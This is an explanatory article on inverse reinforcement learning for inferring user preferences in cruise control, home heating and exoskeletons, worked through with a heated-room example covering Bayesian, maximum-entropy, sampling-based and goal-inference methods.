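# Inferring What People Want from What They Do: Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Human-in-the-Loop Cyber-Physical Systems

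## Machines that share a physical task with a person

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. A program takes a record of a person's actions, searches for the goals and trade-offs that would make those actions sensible, and expresses them as a mathematical function, called a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting this function from observed, optimal behaviour. Control engineers call much the same problem inverse optimal control. The methods have an obvious use in machines that share a physical task with a person, such as a car with driver assistance, a heating controller or a powered walking aid, because these machines can work exactly as designed and still behave in a way the user dislikes.

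All three are cyber-physical systems, meaning that software senses and acts on physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, describes such systems in its glossary entry *cyber-physical systems CPS* (2016) as engineered networks of interacting physical and computational components, and lists traffic management, energy supply and personalised health care among their uses. A companion entry, *cyber physical systems*, also includes human components.

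A cyber-physical system is human-in-the-loop when its behaviour depends on a person's actions while it runs, and affects that person in turn. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, reserves it for systems that rely on a person's decision at key points, and uses "human-on-the-loop" for those that run by themselves but are supervised by someone who can take over. The wider sense covers both kinds of system and suits the study of preferences better, since the person's actions leave a record in both.

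A heating engineer can treat sunshine through a window as a disturbance, an outside influence for the controller to cancel out, but an occupant reacts to the controller. If it lowers the temperature to save energy, someone may get up and raise it again. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025), which treats the power grid and its customers as a human-in-the-loop system, reports that specialists in controlling such systems consider it inadequate to treat people as disturbances for this reason. Two of the main difficulties, according to *New Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control* (Munir, Stankovic and colleagues, 2013), are deriving models of human behaviour and fitting those models into the mathematics of feedback control. IRL supplies one sort of model, which describes people by what they are trying to get.

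In a car, adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set while the road is clear, and adjusts it to keep a safe gap behind a slower vehicle. Pressing the accelerator overrides the system until the driver lets go, and pressing the brake switches it off (Xu, Adouane and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*). A heating controller maintains a set temperature, and the occupant overrides it by turning the thermostat. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn on the body, which can serve as a walking aid. The hip exoskeleton in Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, has two motors that help swing the thighs back and forth. Its wearers used a thumbstick to set when in each stride the help changes direction and when it peaks.

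### Why one setting does not fit everyone

The simplest design gives the machine one objective, fixed at the factory, perhaps with a few settings. *EditFollower* (2024) notes that many cruise controls let the driver choose only between a long, medium or short following distance.

People differ in the assistance they prefer. The eleven walkers studied by Schäfer and colleagues settled on timings that differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. Some of this spread may come from the search itself, since the average walker explored only about half the range covered by the group as a whole. But *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used a different procedure and also found clearly different preferences among users. Thermal preferences vary between people too. In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026), no single algorithm or choice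 of input data was best at predicting every participant's preferences. The building simulator *CityLearn v2* (2024) sorts occupants into types by their thermostat settings and gives each type its own probability of overriding the controller.

One person's preferences can also vary. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial of home heating controllers, records a user who wanted 18 °C for six hours a day and 20 °C for the other eighteen. The average over the day is 19.5 °C, a temperature the user never asked for. Elmalaki (2021) adds in *FaiR-IoT* that a person's preferred room temperature may change even when their mood and activity are the same, and that two people who share a room may want different temperatures at once.

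Some of this variation comes from a change in circumstances rather than a change of mind. Xu and colleagues recorded a single driver on a French motorway and sorted 140 overtakes into three patterns of acceleration: strong, moderate and almost flat. The strong and moderate patterns mostly occurred when the driver began close behind a slower vehicle, and the flat one mostly when the car was already going fast enough to pass. The driver may have wanted the same balance between time and comfort throughout but met different traffic. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, found something similar in nine exoskeleton users, whose preferences tended to be more alike at similar walking speeds or loads than at very different ones. A machine with one fixed setting doesn't suit such people, but one that adjusts its settings to maintain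 the same trade-off might.

Asking people for the trade-off rarely works, because few can give it as numbers. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write that a motorway driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could write down the right weight for each. They report that engineers often adjust the weights by hand until the machine behaves acceptably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how, when the weights are wrong, a learning program can find behaviour that scores highly but that nobody wanted.

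Measuring something easier in place of the trade-off does not solve the problem. When Schäfer and colleagues shifted walkers' preferred timings for a walking aid by up to 8% of a stride, they found no significant change in the energy the walkers spent, although reducing effort may seem the natural objective for such a device. The walkers had probably been choosing partly on comfort. In the home heating trial, two newer controllers cut energy use per degree of outdoor cold by about 18% and 21%, but the old constant setting did best on a standard estimate of how many people would be dissatisfied with the temperature, at 7.3% against 9.9% and 14%. Which controller served the household best depends on how much comfort its members would give up for the saving, which thermometers and energy meters do not measure.

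### The basic terms, in one heated room

A small example is enough to define the terms. Each winter evening, a living room cools to 19 °C, and the occupant either raises the temperature to 21 °C or leaves it alone. A controller records the choice.

| Term | Meaning | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation in which someone acts | Evening, the room at 19 °C, energy at its current price |
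| Action | Something the person or machine can do in that state | Raise the room to 21 °C, or leave it |
| Policy | A rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state | "Raise it on most evenings" |
| Feature | A measured quantity that the reward function may depend on | Warmth; the cost of heating |
| Weight | The number that says how much a feature counts | How much an extra degree matters, compared with extra cost |
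| Reward function | A rule that gives a number to each situation or action, higher meaning more wanted | Warmth and cost, each multiplied by its weight and combined |

The reward has nothing to do with payment. It is a score, and Abbeel and Ng build it in the simplest way, by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. For the room this comes to

reward = (weight of warmth × warmth) − (weight of cost × cost).

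An engineer who prefers to minimise a cost function writes the same thing with the signs reversed. (The cost of heating in the formula is just one feature, and should not be confused with the cost function.)

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and computes a policy that maximizes total reward over time. IRL instead infers the reward function from observed behavior. Here, the controller uses the record of evenings and a model of how the room heats up to find the weights in that function.

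Those weights represent the occupant's preference, a lasting trade-off such as warmth against cost. An intention is the particular goal a person is pursuing now. If the occupant normally keeps the room at 19 °C but raises it on Saturday because guests are coming, the intention has changed for one evening, but the preference may not have changed. In a car, changing lane is an intention, while the gap a driver likes to leave and the delay they will accept to get it reflect a preference. The heating controller needs to keep the guests warm on Saturday without treating the change as a new preference, which would overheat the house for weeks.

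### Ways to learn what someone prefers

Questionnaires are the most direct method, but people do not always fill them in. In the heating trial, occupants could complete a short survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times in the 30 days that one of the controllers ran. A similar method is to let users adjust the machine themselves. Schäfer and colleagues' walkers took about eleven minutes on average to find a setting they liked, and typically tried around thirty. That is quick by the standards of the field, but the method works only if the machine has a few adjustable numbers whose effects the user can feel.

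A comparison requires less of the person, who tries two options and says which is better. The hip exoskeleton system in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* updated its reward weights after each such choice. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, also used comparisons to tune a building controller, because they could not measure the occupants' satisfaction directly. In a two-month simulation, their method improved satisfaction by up to 23% over the standard controller. People find comparisons easier than ratings, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, but each answer provides little information. Comparing settings on a walking aid also takes physical effort because, as Baek and colleagues point out, the user has to walk or lift with each setting before judging it.

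A third way is to learn from corrections. When a driver presses the accelerator because the cruise control is too slow, the press is evidence that the previous speed was wrong, and the speed the driver then chooses is evidence of a better one. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed controller that revises its plan for a stretch of road after such interventions. Among 43 people in a driving simulator, satisfaction rose and drivers intervened less often.

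Finally, a machine can learn from what people do anyway, without meaning to teach it. Corrections can overlap with this, since an occupant who turns up the thermostat to get warm is also overruling the controller. This evidence takes no extra effort from the person and accumulates for as long as they use the system. It also comes from choices with real consequences, because the occupant will sit in the room and pay the bill. Kaufmann and colleagues judge such information to be often much easier to obtain than deliberate feedback, and possibly more detailed, though harder to learn from. Collecting it also intrudes on privacy, which Pfister counts among the main concerns for systems that monitor the people who work with them.

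The easiest data to collect on a driver come from manual driving, but drivers may not want an assistance system to drive the way they do. Schwager and colleagues found that studies disagree on this. Some report that drivers like assistance that resembles their own driving, and others report that all drivers want something more defensive. This is a good reason to observe people while the assistance is running, when their actions are at least a response to it.

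### Inferring the reason instead of copying the action

Imitation learning copies a person's recorded behaviour. It fits a policy directly to the record, so that the machine takes the action the person took in the most similar state. It needs no reward function, and it may be enough where conditions stay the same.

Abbeel and Ng observe that a car that blindly followed an expert's recorded path would fail, because the surrounding traffic is different every time. Even on an identical road, copying what a driver did can fail to produce what the driver wanted. Schwager and colleagues describe a driver who pressed the accelerator four times while the car slowed for two successive lower speed limits. When asked, the driver said they would have liked the car to slow later and more smoothly, which replaying the four presses would not have achieved.

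If the energy supplier triples the evening price, a policy copied from an occupant who has raised the room's temperature every evening will still raise it. Adding the price to the policy's inputs would not help, because the record contains no evening at the new price. A controller with the occupant's reward function can use the higher price to recalculate the scores of both actions. The occupant values the extra warmth as much as before, but if the higher cost now outweighs it, the controller leaves the room at 19 °C.

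The main argument for IRL over imitation is that a learned reward function can still apply when conditions change. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but they present this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning, not as something they tested. The argument also depends on learning the right reward function, and their algorithm can succeed without recovering it. The algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy that performs about as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward function, in the environment where the expert acted. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) separates two uses of IRL: learning a policy from an expert, and learning the rewards for their own sake. A heating controller that has to cope with a new price needs to learn the rewards.

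The room example also shows how hard that can be. If the occupant has raised the temperature every evening at the old price, the record suggests that two extra degrees were worth more to them than the old cost. But it doesn't show how much more, so it can't establish whether the controller should raise the temperature at three times the price.

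## Computing a reward function from observed actions

The calculation starts with a list of the states a person was in and the action they took in each. The program also needs the features that might matter to them and, in most methods, a model of the physical system that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Together, the states, actions and probabilities make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in which each choice affects the situation where the next one arises. The output is either a single set of feature weights or a posterior, which gives the probability of each possible reward function given the observed behaviour.

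Most methods compute the reward function by repeated correction. The program proposes reward weights, works out how a person with those weights would act, compares the result with the recorded actions, and changes the weights to reduce the mismatch. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists have used much the same procedure since the 1980s to infer what people value from their choices over time.

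Predicting how a person would act requires considering later rewards as well as the immediate one. For example, a driver who brakes gently now loses a little time but may avoid braking hard later. The usual measure is the action's value, Q(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the rewards that follow if the person acts as well as possible from then on. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to rewards further in the future.

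The heated room needs no such forecast, because it is back at 19 °C the next evening whatever the occupant does. Raising the heat adds 2 degrees and costs 1 euro. Let θ be the value in euros that the occupant places on one degree, equal to the weight of warmth divided by the weight of cost. The reward is 2θ − 1 for raising the heat and 0 for leaving it alone. Over five evenings, the occupant raises the heat four times and leaves it alone once, and the controller has to estimate θ from these choices.

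### Rewards that make the record optimal

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally and looked for rewards that would make this true. Suppose the rewards depend only on the state. List them in a column R, and let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to every other when the person takes the observed action. The long-run value of each state, V, is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the person goes next:

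V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no alternative action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. If Pₐ is the table for an alternative action a, then P₁V must be at least as large as PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the comparison of next states from the general rule for optimal decisions. The reward of the present state drops out because the person collects it whichever action they take. This leaves a set of linear inequalities in R, one for each pair of state and alternative action, and standard software can solve very large sets of these.

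Many reward functions satisfy the inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere. To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for the rewards that put the observed action furthest ahead of the next best one. They also capped the size of the rewards and added a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. Parr (2024) explains in *Learning From Observing Behavior* that when no useful reward function satisfies every inequality, the program can penalize each violation instead.

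The heated room is one of those cases. Raising the heat is optimal only if θ is at least 0.5, and leaving it alone is optimal only if θ is at most 0.5. Both are optimal only if θ is exactly 0.5, which means the occupant does not care either way. That is an odd conclusion about someone who turned up the heat on four evenings out of five and may have come home late or forgotten on the fifth. A method that allows no mistakes must give the fifth evening as much weight as the other four combined.

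### Matching totals and leaving a margin

Abbeel and Ng compared a policy's feature totals with the person's, so they did not need the person to be optimal. Let μ(π) be the list of feature totals that policy π produces on average, with later steps discounted. With weights w, the policy's expected total reward is w·μ(π), the sum of each total multiplied by its weight. If the weights are bounded, a policy whose totals are close to the person's therefore earns close to the person's reward, whatever the true weights are.

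Abbeel and Ng find such a policy in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the person outscores every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Stop when the margin is small enough, and mix the collected policies in the proportions that best reproduce the person's totals.

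They proved an upper limit on the number of rounds that depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Each round still requires solving a complete planning problem, which may be slow.

The occupant of the heated room gains 1.6 degrees and spends €0.80 on an average evening. Suppose the algorithm starts with a policy of never raising the heat, which gains and spends nothing. The weights that best separate the occupant from this policy are positive for both warmth and spending. The best policy under those weights is to raise the heat every evening, which gains 2 degrees and spends €1. Mixing four parts of this policy with one part of the first reproduces the occupant's averages exactly, so the algorithm stops. In Abbeel and Ng's version of mixing, the controller picks one of the two policies at the start, with odds of four to one in favor of raising the heat, and keeps to it.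 The totals match on average, but the weights are wrong because they count spending as a benefit.

Ratliff and colleagues (2006) put more pressure on the weights in a method called maximum margin planning. The person's behaviour must beat each alternative by a margin, and the margin is wider for alternatives that differ more from what the person did. Because real behaviour may not meet such a demand, each demonstration i also gets some slack, ζᵢ, an allowance for falling short. In a simplified form of the version that Oh gives, the program has to

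minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the ζᵢ),

subject to w·μᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μ + (difference between μ and μᵢ) for every alternative μ.

The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets how heavily slack counts against them.

In the heated room, let the margin be €1 whenever the alternative is the other action. On an evening when the occupant raised the heat, the reward 2θ − 1 has to be at least 1, so the slack is 2 − 2θ until θ reaches 1 and zero after that. The evening when they left it alone needs a slack of 2θ. Increasing θ from 0 to 1 therefore reduces the slack on four evenings and increases it on one, while going beyond 1 only increases it. If slack is penalised heavily enough that the size of the weights doesn't matter, the answer is θ = 1. This is more plausible than 0.5, but it depends heavily on the margin. A margin of €2 would give θ = 1.5 for the same five evenings, and the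 occupant's behaviour doesn't show which margin is right.

Rawat and Rust report a broader objection to margin methods from Ziebart and colleagues (2010). These methods require the recorded behaviour to score clearly higher than every alternative under a single reward function. But real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor, and the list of features always leaves out something the person cared about.

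### Giving each choice a probability

The usual remedy is the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes better actions exponentially more likely without making them certain:

P(action a in state s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(βQ(s, b)) over every available action b).

The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always choosing the best. For the heated room, the rule gives

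P(raise) = exp(β(2θ − 1)) / (exp(β(2θ − 1)) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2θ − 1))).

Economists call this formula the multinomial logit. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, but that the observer cannot see some of their reasons. If those hidden reasons add a random amount to the value of each action, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the same formula. Ramachandran and Amir, who brought the rule into IRL, instead treated departures from the best action as the person's errors. Both interpretations give the same probabilities for a single choice, but a heating controller might reasonably correct an error, whereas it ought to respect a hidden reason such as a sick child in the room.

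Suppose that β = 1 and the controller considers only two values of θ, 1 (a degree is worth €1 to the occupant) and 0 (it is worth nothing). The probability that the occupant raises the heat on a given evening is 0.731 if θ = 1 and 0.269 if θ = 0. Raising the heat is therefore 0.731/0.269 = e, or about 2.72, times as likely if θ = 1, and leaving it alone is less likely by the same factor.

If the two candidates start at even odds, the four raises multiply the odds for θ = 1 by e⁴, to about 55 to 1. The single leave, on the fifth evening, divides them by e, lowering them to e³, or about 20 to 1. The posterior probability of θ = 1 is then 0.953.

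The starting odds are the prior, and they matter when the record is this short. If the controller had started with odds of nine to one against θ = 1, perhaps because few earlier occupants cared about warmth, the same evenings would raise the probability of θ = 1 to only 0.69.

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL applies this procedure to every possible reward function. The posterior for each one is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of every recorded action under that reward function. This assumes that the person's policy stays the same throughout the record, so the order of the evenings makes no difference. An engineer can use the prior to include what they already know. If most states probably don't matter to the person, a prior concentrated near zero is suitable. If the task has a goal, a better prior favors reward functions with high rewards in a few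 states and low rewards in many. Ng and Russell's method is a special case in which the person always acts optimally and the program reports only the most probable reward function under a prior concentrated near zero.

Turning odds into probabilities takes one division when there are two candidate reward functions, but it would take an integral over a thousand dimensions if each of a thousand states had its own reward. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the integral by sampling. Their program, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and repeatedly generates a small random change, which it accepts or rejects based on the ratio of the posterior probabilities with and without the change. The unknown integral divides both probabilities, so it cancels. Over many steps, the program visits each region of reward functions roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, and the average of the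 visited reward functions is the estimate.

They tested this on random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using two nearly optimal simulated agents. One had stopped learning early and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did. Both agents were built to maximise the reward, as the method assumes, so the test gives little evidence of how well it would work with people.

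Finding the Q-values is the slow part, because a new reward function may require a new plan. PolicyWalk saves some work by keeping the current plan until a change in the rewards makes another one better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead samples Q-values and computes the rewards that would produce them, which takes much less computation. The simpler calculation also makes it easy to find which direction raises the posterior, so the sampler can take larger steps in better directions. The paper extends this kind of sampling to continuous states, which physical systems usually have.

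### Scoring whole trajectories

In 2008 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the exponential rule from single actions to whole trajectories. A trajectory τ is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as one drive across town, and f(τ) is its list of feature totals. Leaving β at 1, the rule is

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(τ′)) over every trajectory τ′ that the person could have taken. This normalising sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

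Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the feature totals in the record. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, because it adds the least structure beyond what the totals require. The method is named after this choice, which produces the exponential form above.

Scoring whole trajectories gives different probabilities from scoring one action at a time. For example, a driver might have three routes with equal rewards, one starting with a left turn and two sharing a right turn before they divide. Under Ramachandran and Amir's rule, both turns are equally good at the first junction, so the driver takes each half the time. The left route then has a probability of one half, and the other two have one quarter each. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third. Rawat and Rust consider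 the uneven split a defect, called label bias, because it favours routes with fewer branches even though their rewards are no higher. This does not establish whether real drivers have the same bias.

To fit the weights, the program looks for those that make the recorded trajectories most probable. Let f̄ be the average of the feature totals in the record. The average log-probability of a recorded trajectory is then

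L(w) = w·f̄ − log Z(w).

The slope of the first term is f̄. For the second term, differentiating the logarithm gives

∇log Z(w) = (1/Z(w)) × the sum of f(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) over all τ = the sum of P(τ) f(τ) over all τ.

This is the average of the feature totals that the model expects from a person with weights w. The slope of L is therefore

∇L(w) = observed features − expected features.

The weight on warmth goes up when the model predicts less warmth on average than the person chose, and down when it predicts more. The adjustments stop when the two averages agree, which is the match that Abbeel and Ng aimed for directly. Here, though, the match has to come from the weights, because they alone determine the distribution.

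The heated room has one unknown weight, θ, so the fit takes only a few lines. The occupant gained 8 degrees over the five evenings. At θ = 0 the model predicts a gain of 5 × 0.269 × 2 = 2.69 degrees, which is 5.31 too low. Adding a tenth of this shortfall to θ raises it to 0.53. Repeating the step raises θ to 0.82, then 0.96, until it settles at 1.19, where P(raise) is 0.8 and the predicted gain matches the observed 8 degrees.

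The controller can use that estimate to predict what the occupant would prefer if the price tripled. Raising the heat would then have a reward of 2 × 1.19 − 3, or about −0.6, so the controller should leave the room at 19 °C, although five evenings give only a rough estimate of θ. The estimate is finite only because the occupant did nothing on one of those evenings. If they had raised the heat on all five, a larger θ would always fit the record better, so the estimate would grow without limit. A prior, or a penalty on large weights, would keep it finite, but the engineer's choice of prior or penalty would then largely determine its value.

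For systems with a modest number of states, the program does not have to list every trajectory. It can work backwards from the end of the task, calculating for each state a "soft" value that takes all the available actions into account instead of only the best:

V(s) = log(the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a),

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V over the possible next states. Each action then has probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). A forward pass follows these probabilities from the starting state to find the expected features, and the program updates the weights and begins again.

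When outcomes depend partly on chance, such as whether the road turns out to be icy, a good trajectory may reflect luck as well as choice. The 2008 formula tends to credit the driver with both, so the fitted model looks too risk-seeking. Ziebart and colleagues' later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the person's choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) clarifies how this relates to choosing the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer. With a finite record, they still agree if each action's outcome is certain. If outcomes are random, however, maximising the probability may leave the program stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The causal entropy version avoids this problem as long as the reward is a weighted sum of features.

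### When the trajectories are too many to add up

A driver's steering and speed vary continuously, so Z(w) becomes an integral over every path and speed profile the car could follow. Dividing the road into small cells still leaves too many states for the backward calculation. A car's position, heading and speed take at least four numbers to describe. With 100 steps for each, there are 100 million states, and a second car raises the total to 10¹⁶. The program would have to go through all of them again each time the weights change.

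*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) replaces the integral with a sum over a manageable set of sampled trajectories. For each recorded drive, the program generates alternatives with the same start and destination. It lays out paths that avoid collisions, smooths them so that a car could follow them, and then gives each path a range of speeds around the fastest one that the car's physical limits allow. Where two cars approach a junction, it produces some samples in which the driver yields and others in which the driver goes first.

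If τ₁ to τ_K are the samples for one drive, the approximation is

Z(w) ≈ exp(w·f(τ₁)) + … + exp(w·f(τ_K)).

The expected features become an average over the samples, in which each trajectory counts in proportion to exp(w·f(τ)). The program has to generate the samples only once. When the weights change, it recalculates how much each sample counts, which takes much less time than planning new drives.

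Uneven samples can bias the estimated reward. Suppose the sampler for the heated room produced three copies of "leave" for every "raise". At θ = 1, the estimated chance of raising the heat would fall from 0.731 to e/(e + 3), or 0.475. To match the occupant's four raises in five, the program would have to increase θ to 1.74, compared with the correct 1.19. The occupant would seem to value warmth much more than they do because of how the engineer drew the samples. Wu and colleagues reduce this bias by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories.

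Other approximations avoid drawing a broad set of samples. One uses only the shape of the reward function near each recorded trajectory, which works best when the person was near the optimum. Another replaces the average over all trajectories with the single best one, so it must solve a planning problem at every step. Wu and colleagues compared their method with both on recorded roundabout traffic and found that theirs predicted the drivers' trajectories more accurately. But they fitted one reward function to all the drivers, which they describe as an average. Adapting a car to a particular driver would require fitting a reward function to that driver's own record.

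A sampler like theirs requires engineers to know in advance what sensible driving looks like. When they lack that knowledge, they can use guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), which trains a policy to supply the samples. The policy improves alongside the reward function, so it increasingly produces the trajectories that matter most. Because it produces some trajectories too often, the program divides each one's contribution by the probability that the policy would produce it. The reward function can be a neural network, so engineers do not have to choose the features by hand, but the resulting trade-offs are harder to interpret.

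### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Entropy-based methods still dominate. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called the causal version the most popular formulation of IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) described the entropy term as central to modern algorithms. Much recent work keeps the exponential choice rule but changes how the program solves the planning problem inside it.

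Adversarial methods, the main family for large problems, train two models against each other. A policy produces behaviour, and a discriminator learns to tell that behaviour from the person's. The policy improves by making the two harder to tell apart. Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, points out the resemblance to maximum margin methods, which also look for a reward that separates the person from a growing set of imitations. In adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018, the discriminator has separate terms for the immediate reward and the value of reaching the next state. This is meant to recover a reward that still works when the physical system changes. In one of their tests, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A policy from an earlier adversarial method without this separation failed completely, but the robot learned a new way of crawling when trained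 on the separated reward.

Their proof that the division works covers only deterministic systems with rewards that depend on the state alone. It does not cover the heated room, because the heating bill depends on the action. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose study Rawat and Rust describe, got around this for people reading serialised fiction. A reader can always stop, so the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero and measured the reward for reading on relative to that. A neural network's trade-offs are hard to interpret, so Liang and colleagues (2025) fitted an ordinary logit model to the trained network's predicted choices.

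Some recent work still uses simple weighted rewards. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) represents each person by the weights they put on several values, and learns those weights with adapted forms of IRL and of learning from comparisons. The tests were simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a network based on Shanghai's roads. A handful of weights is easier to work with than a large neural network when a machine has to explain or adjust a trade-off, such as one between comfort and cost.

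A third line of work needs no model of how the system responds to each action. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) and Kang and colleagues (2025) estimate the long-run value of actions directly from recorded transitions, much as reinforcement learning programs do. This helps when nobody can specify the probabilities, as with other drivers' reactions. Rawat and Rust warn that it also assumes the people observed had accurate expectations about the results of their actions. The recorded transitions describe only the system that produced them, so if the house gets a new heat pump that warms the room half as fast, the controller will need a model of the new system before it can use the old occupant's preferences.

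## Separating the present intention from lasting preferences

The calculations for the heated room assumed a single reward function for all five evenings. But the occupant may have had guests on some of them. Turning up the heat could then reflect a lasting preference for warmth, an intention to keep the guests comfortable, or both, and the thermostat would record the same action in each case. *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) defines a preference as how a person likes to approach their current goal. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, makes the same distinction between a task, such as putting a mug on the table, and a preference, such as turning its handle outward.

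A person's present intention is easier to infer when their lasting preferences are known, and vice versa. Someone who likes to swing wide to the left before turning right will seem to be heading left, unless the machine has already learned their habit. But it can learn that habit only if it has identified that they were going right.

### Inferring the goal from successive movements

Suppose first that the machine knows how people move towards a goal and has to work out which goal it is. Bayesian goal inference, also called inverse planning, compares a list of possible goals:

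P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The program computes the first factor on the right by planning a route to each goal and applying the Boltzmann choice rule to each step. The last factor is the prior. The calculation is the same as in Bayesian IRL, except that the candidates are goals instead of sets of weights.

A person with a powered walking aid is in a corridor, with the kitchen at the left end and the bathroom at the right. If they are going to the kitchen, a step to the left makes the trip two steps shorter than a step to the right. With a rationality parameter of 0.5 per step, they step left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 2)), or 0.731. If they are going to the bathroom, they step left with probability 0.269. Each step to the left therefore multiplies the odds on the kitchen by e, just as each warm evening did for the occupant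 who valued warmth. Starting from even odds, three steps to the left raise the probability of the kitchen to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95. The steps from an armchair to the corridor would have left the odds unchanged, because they serve both goals equally.

People also change their minds. The program can allow for this by assuming a small chance, say 10%, that the goal changes after each step. The table gives the probability that the goal is the kitchen when the person takes three steps left and then two right.

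| Step | Goal cannot change | 10% chance of a change after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Left | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Left | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Right | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Right | 0.73 | 0.36 |

If the program assumes the goal is fixed, it still rates the kitchen as more likely after the person has turned round and taken two steps away from it. If it allows the goal to change, it gives older steps less weight and already rates the bathroom as more likely. However, its estimate is then slightly less certain while the person walks steadily in one direction.

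Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared such calculations with human judgment in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Sixteen people watched dots move through simple mazes and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. A model that allowed the dot's goal to change correlated with their ratings at 0.97, against 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. A simpler rule that used only the latest movement reached 0.96, because most of the paths were easy to interpret. It failed when the latest steps fitted two goals and only the earlier path distinguished them.

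Some of that earlier evidence came from routes the dot did not take. When the dot went around a solid wall, viewers gave two of the goals similar probabilities. When the wall had a gap that gave a shortcut to one of them, the same detour made that goal seem less likely. A program needs a map of the available routes to make this inference. The experiment shows that inverse planning resembles the way people guess at goals, but not that those guesses would be right about a real person with a walking aid.

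Baker and colleagues also sketched a fuller model, in which general preferences last across situations and produce a new goal in each, but they did not build it.

### A shared term in every task

One way to represent both causes is to add them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) write a person's reward as θ + R, where R is the known reward for the current task and θ is unknown and stays the same across tasks. For a car that has to park, R rewards getting into the space, and θ might include not boxing in the neighbouring cars. In general θ is a list of weights, but in the heated room it is the single number used so far, the value in euros of one degree.

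Watching one task cannot establish θ, because infinitely many values would produce the same behaviour. Amin and colleagues prove that a program that chooses the tasks can find θ quickly by a form of binary search. Suppose the occupant always makes the better choice, and their θ lies between 0 and 2. The controller charges €2 for the two extra degrees. If the occupant pays, θ is at least 1, so the next price is €3, which tests whether θ is at least 1.5. Each evening's choice halves the range, which is about 6 cents wide after five evenings. Real occupants are less consistent, and heating controllers do not set energy prices. When the program cannot choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues' method relies on the person to demonstrate the right behaviour whenever the machine makes a serious mistake.

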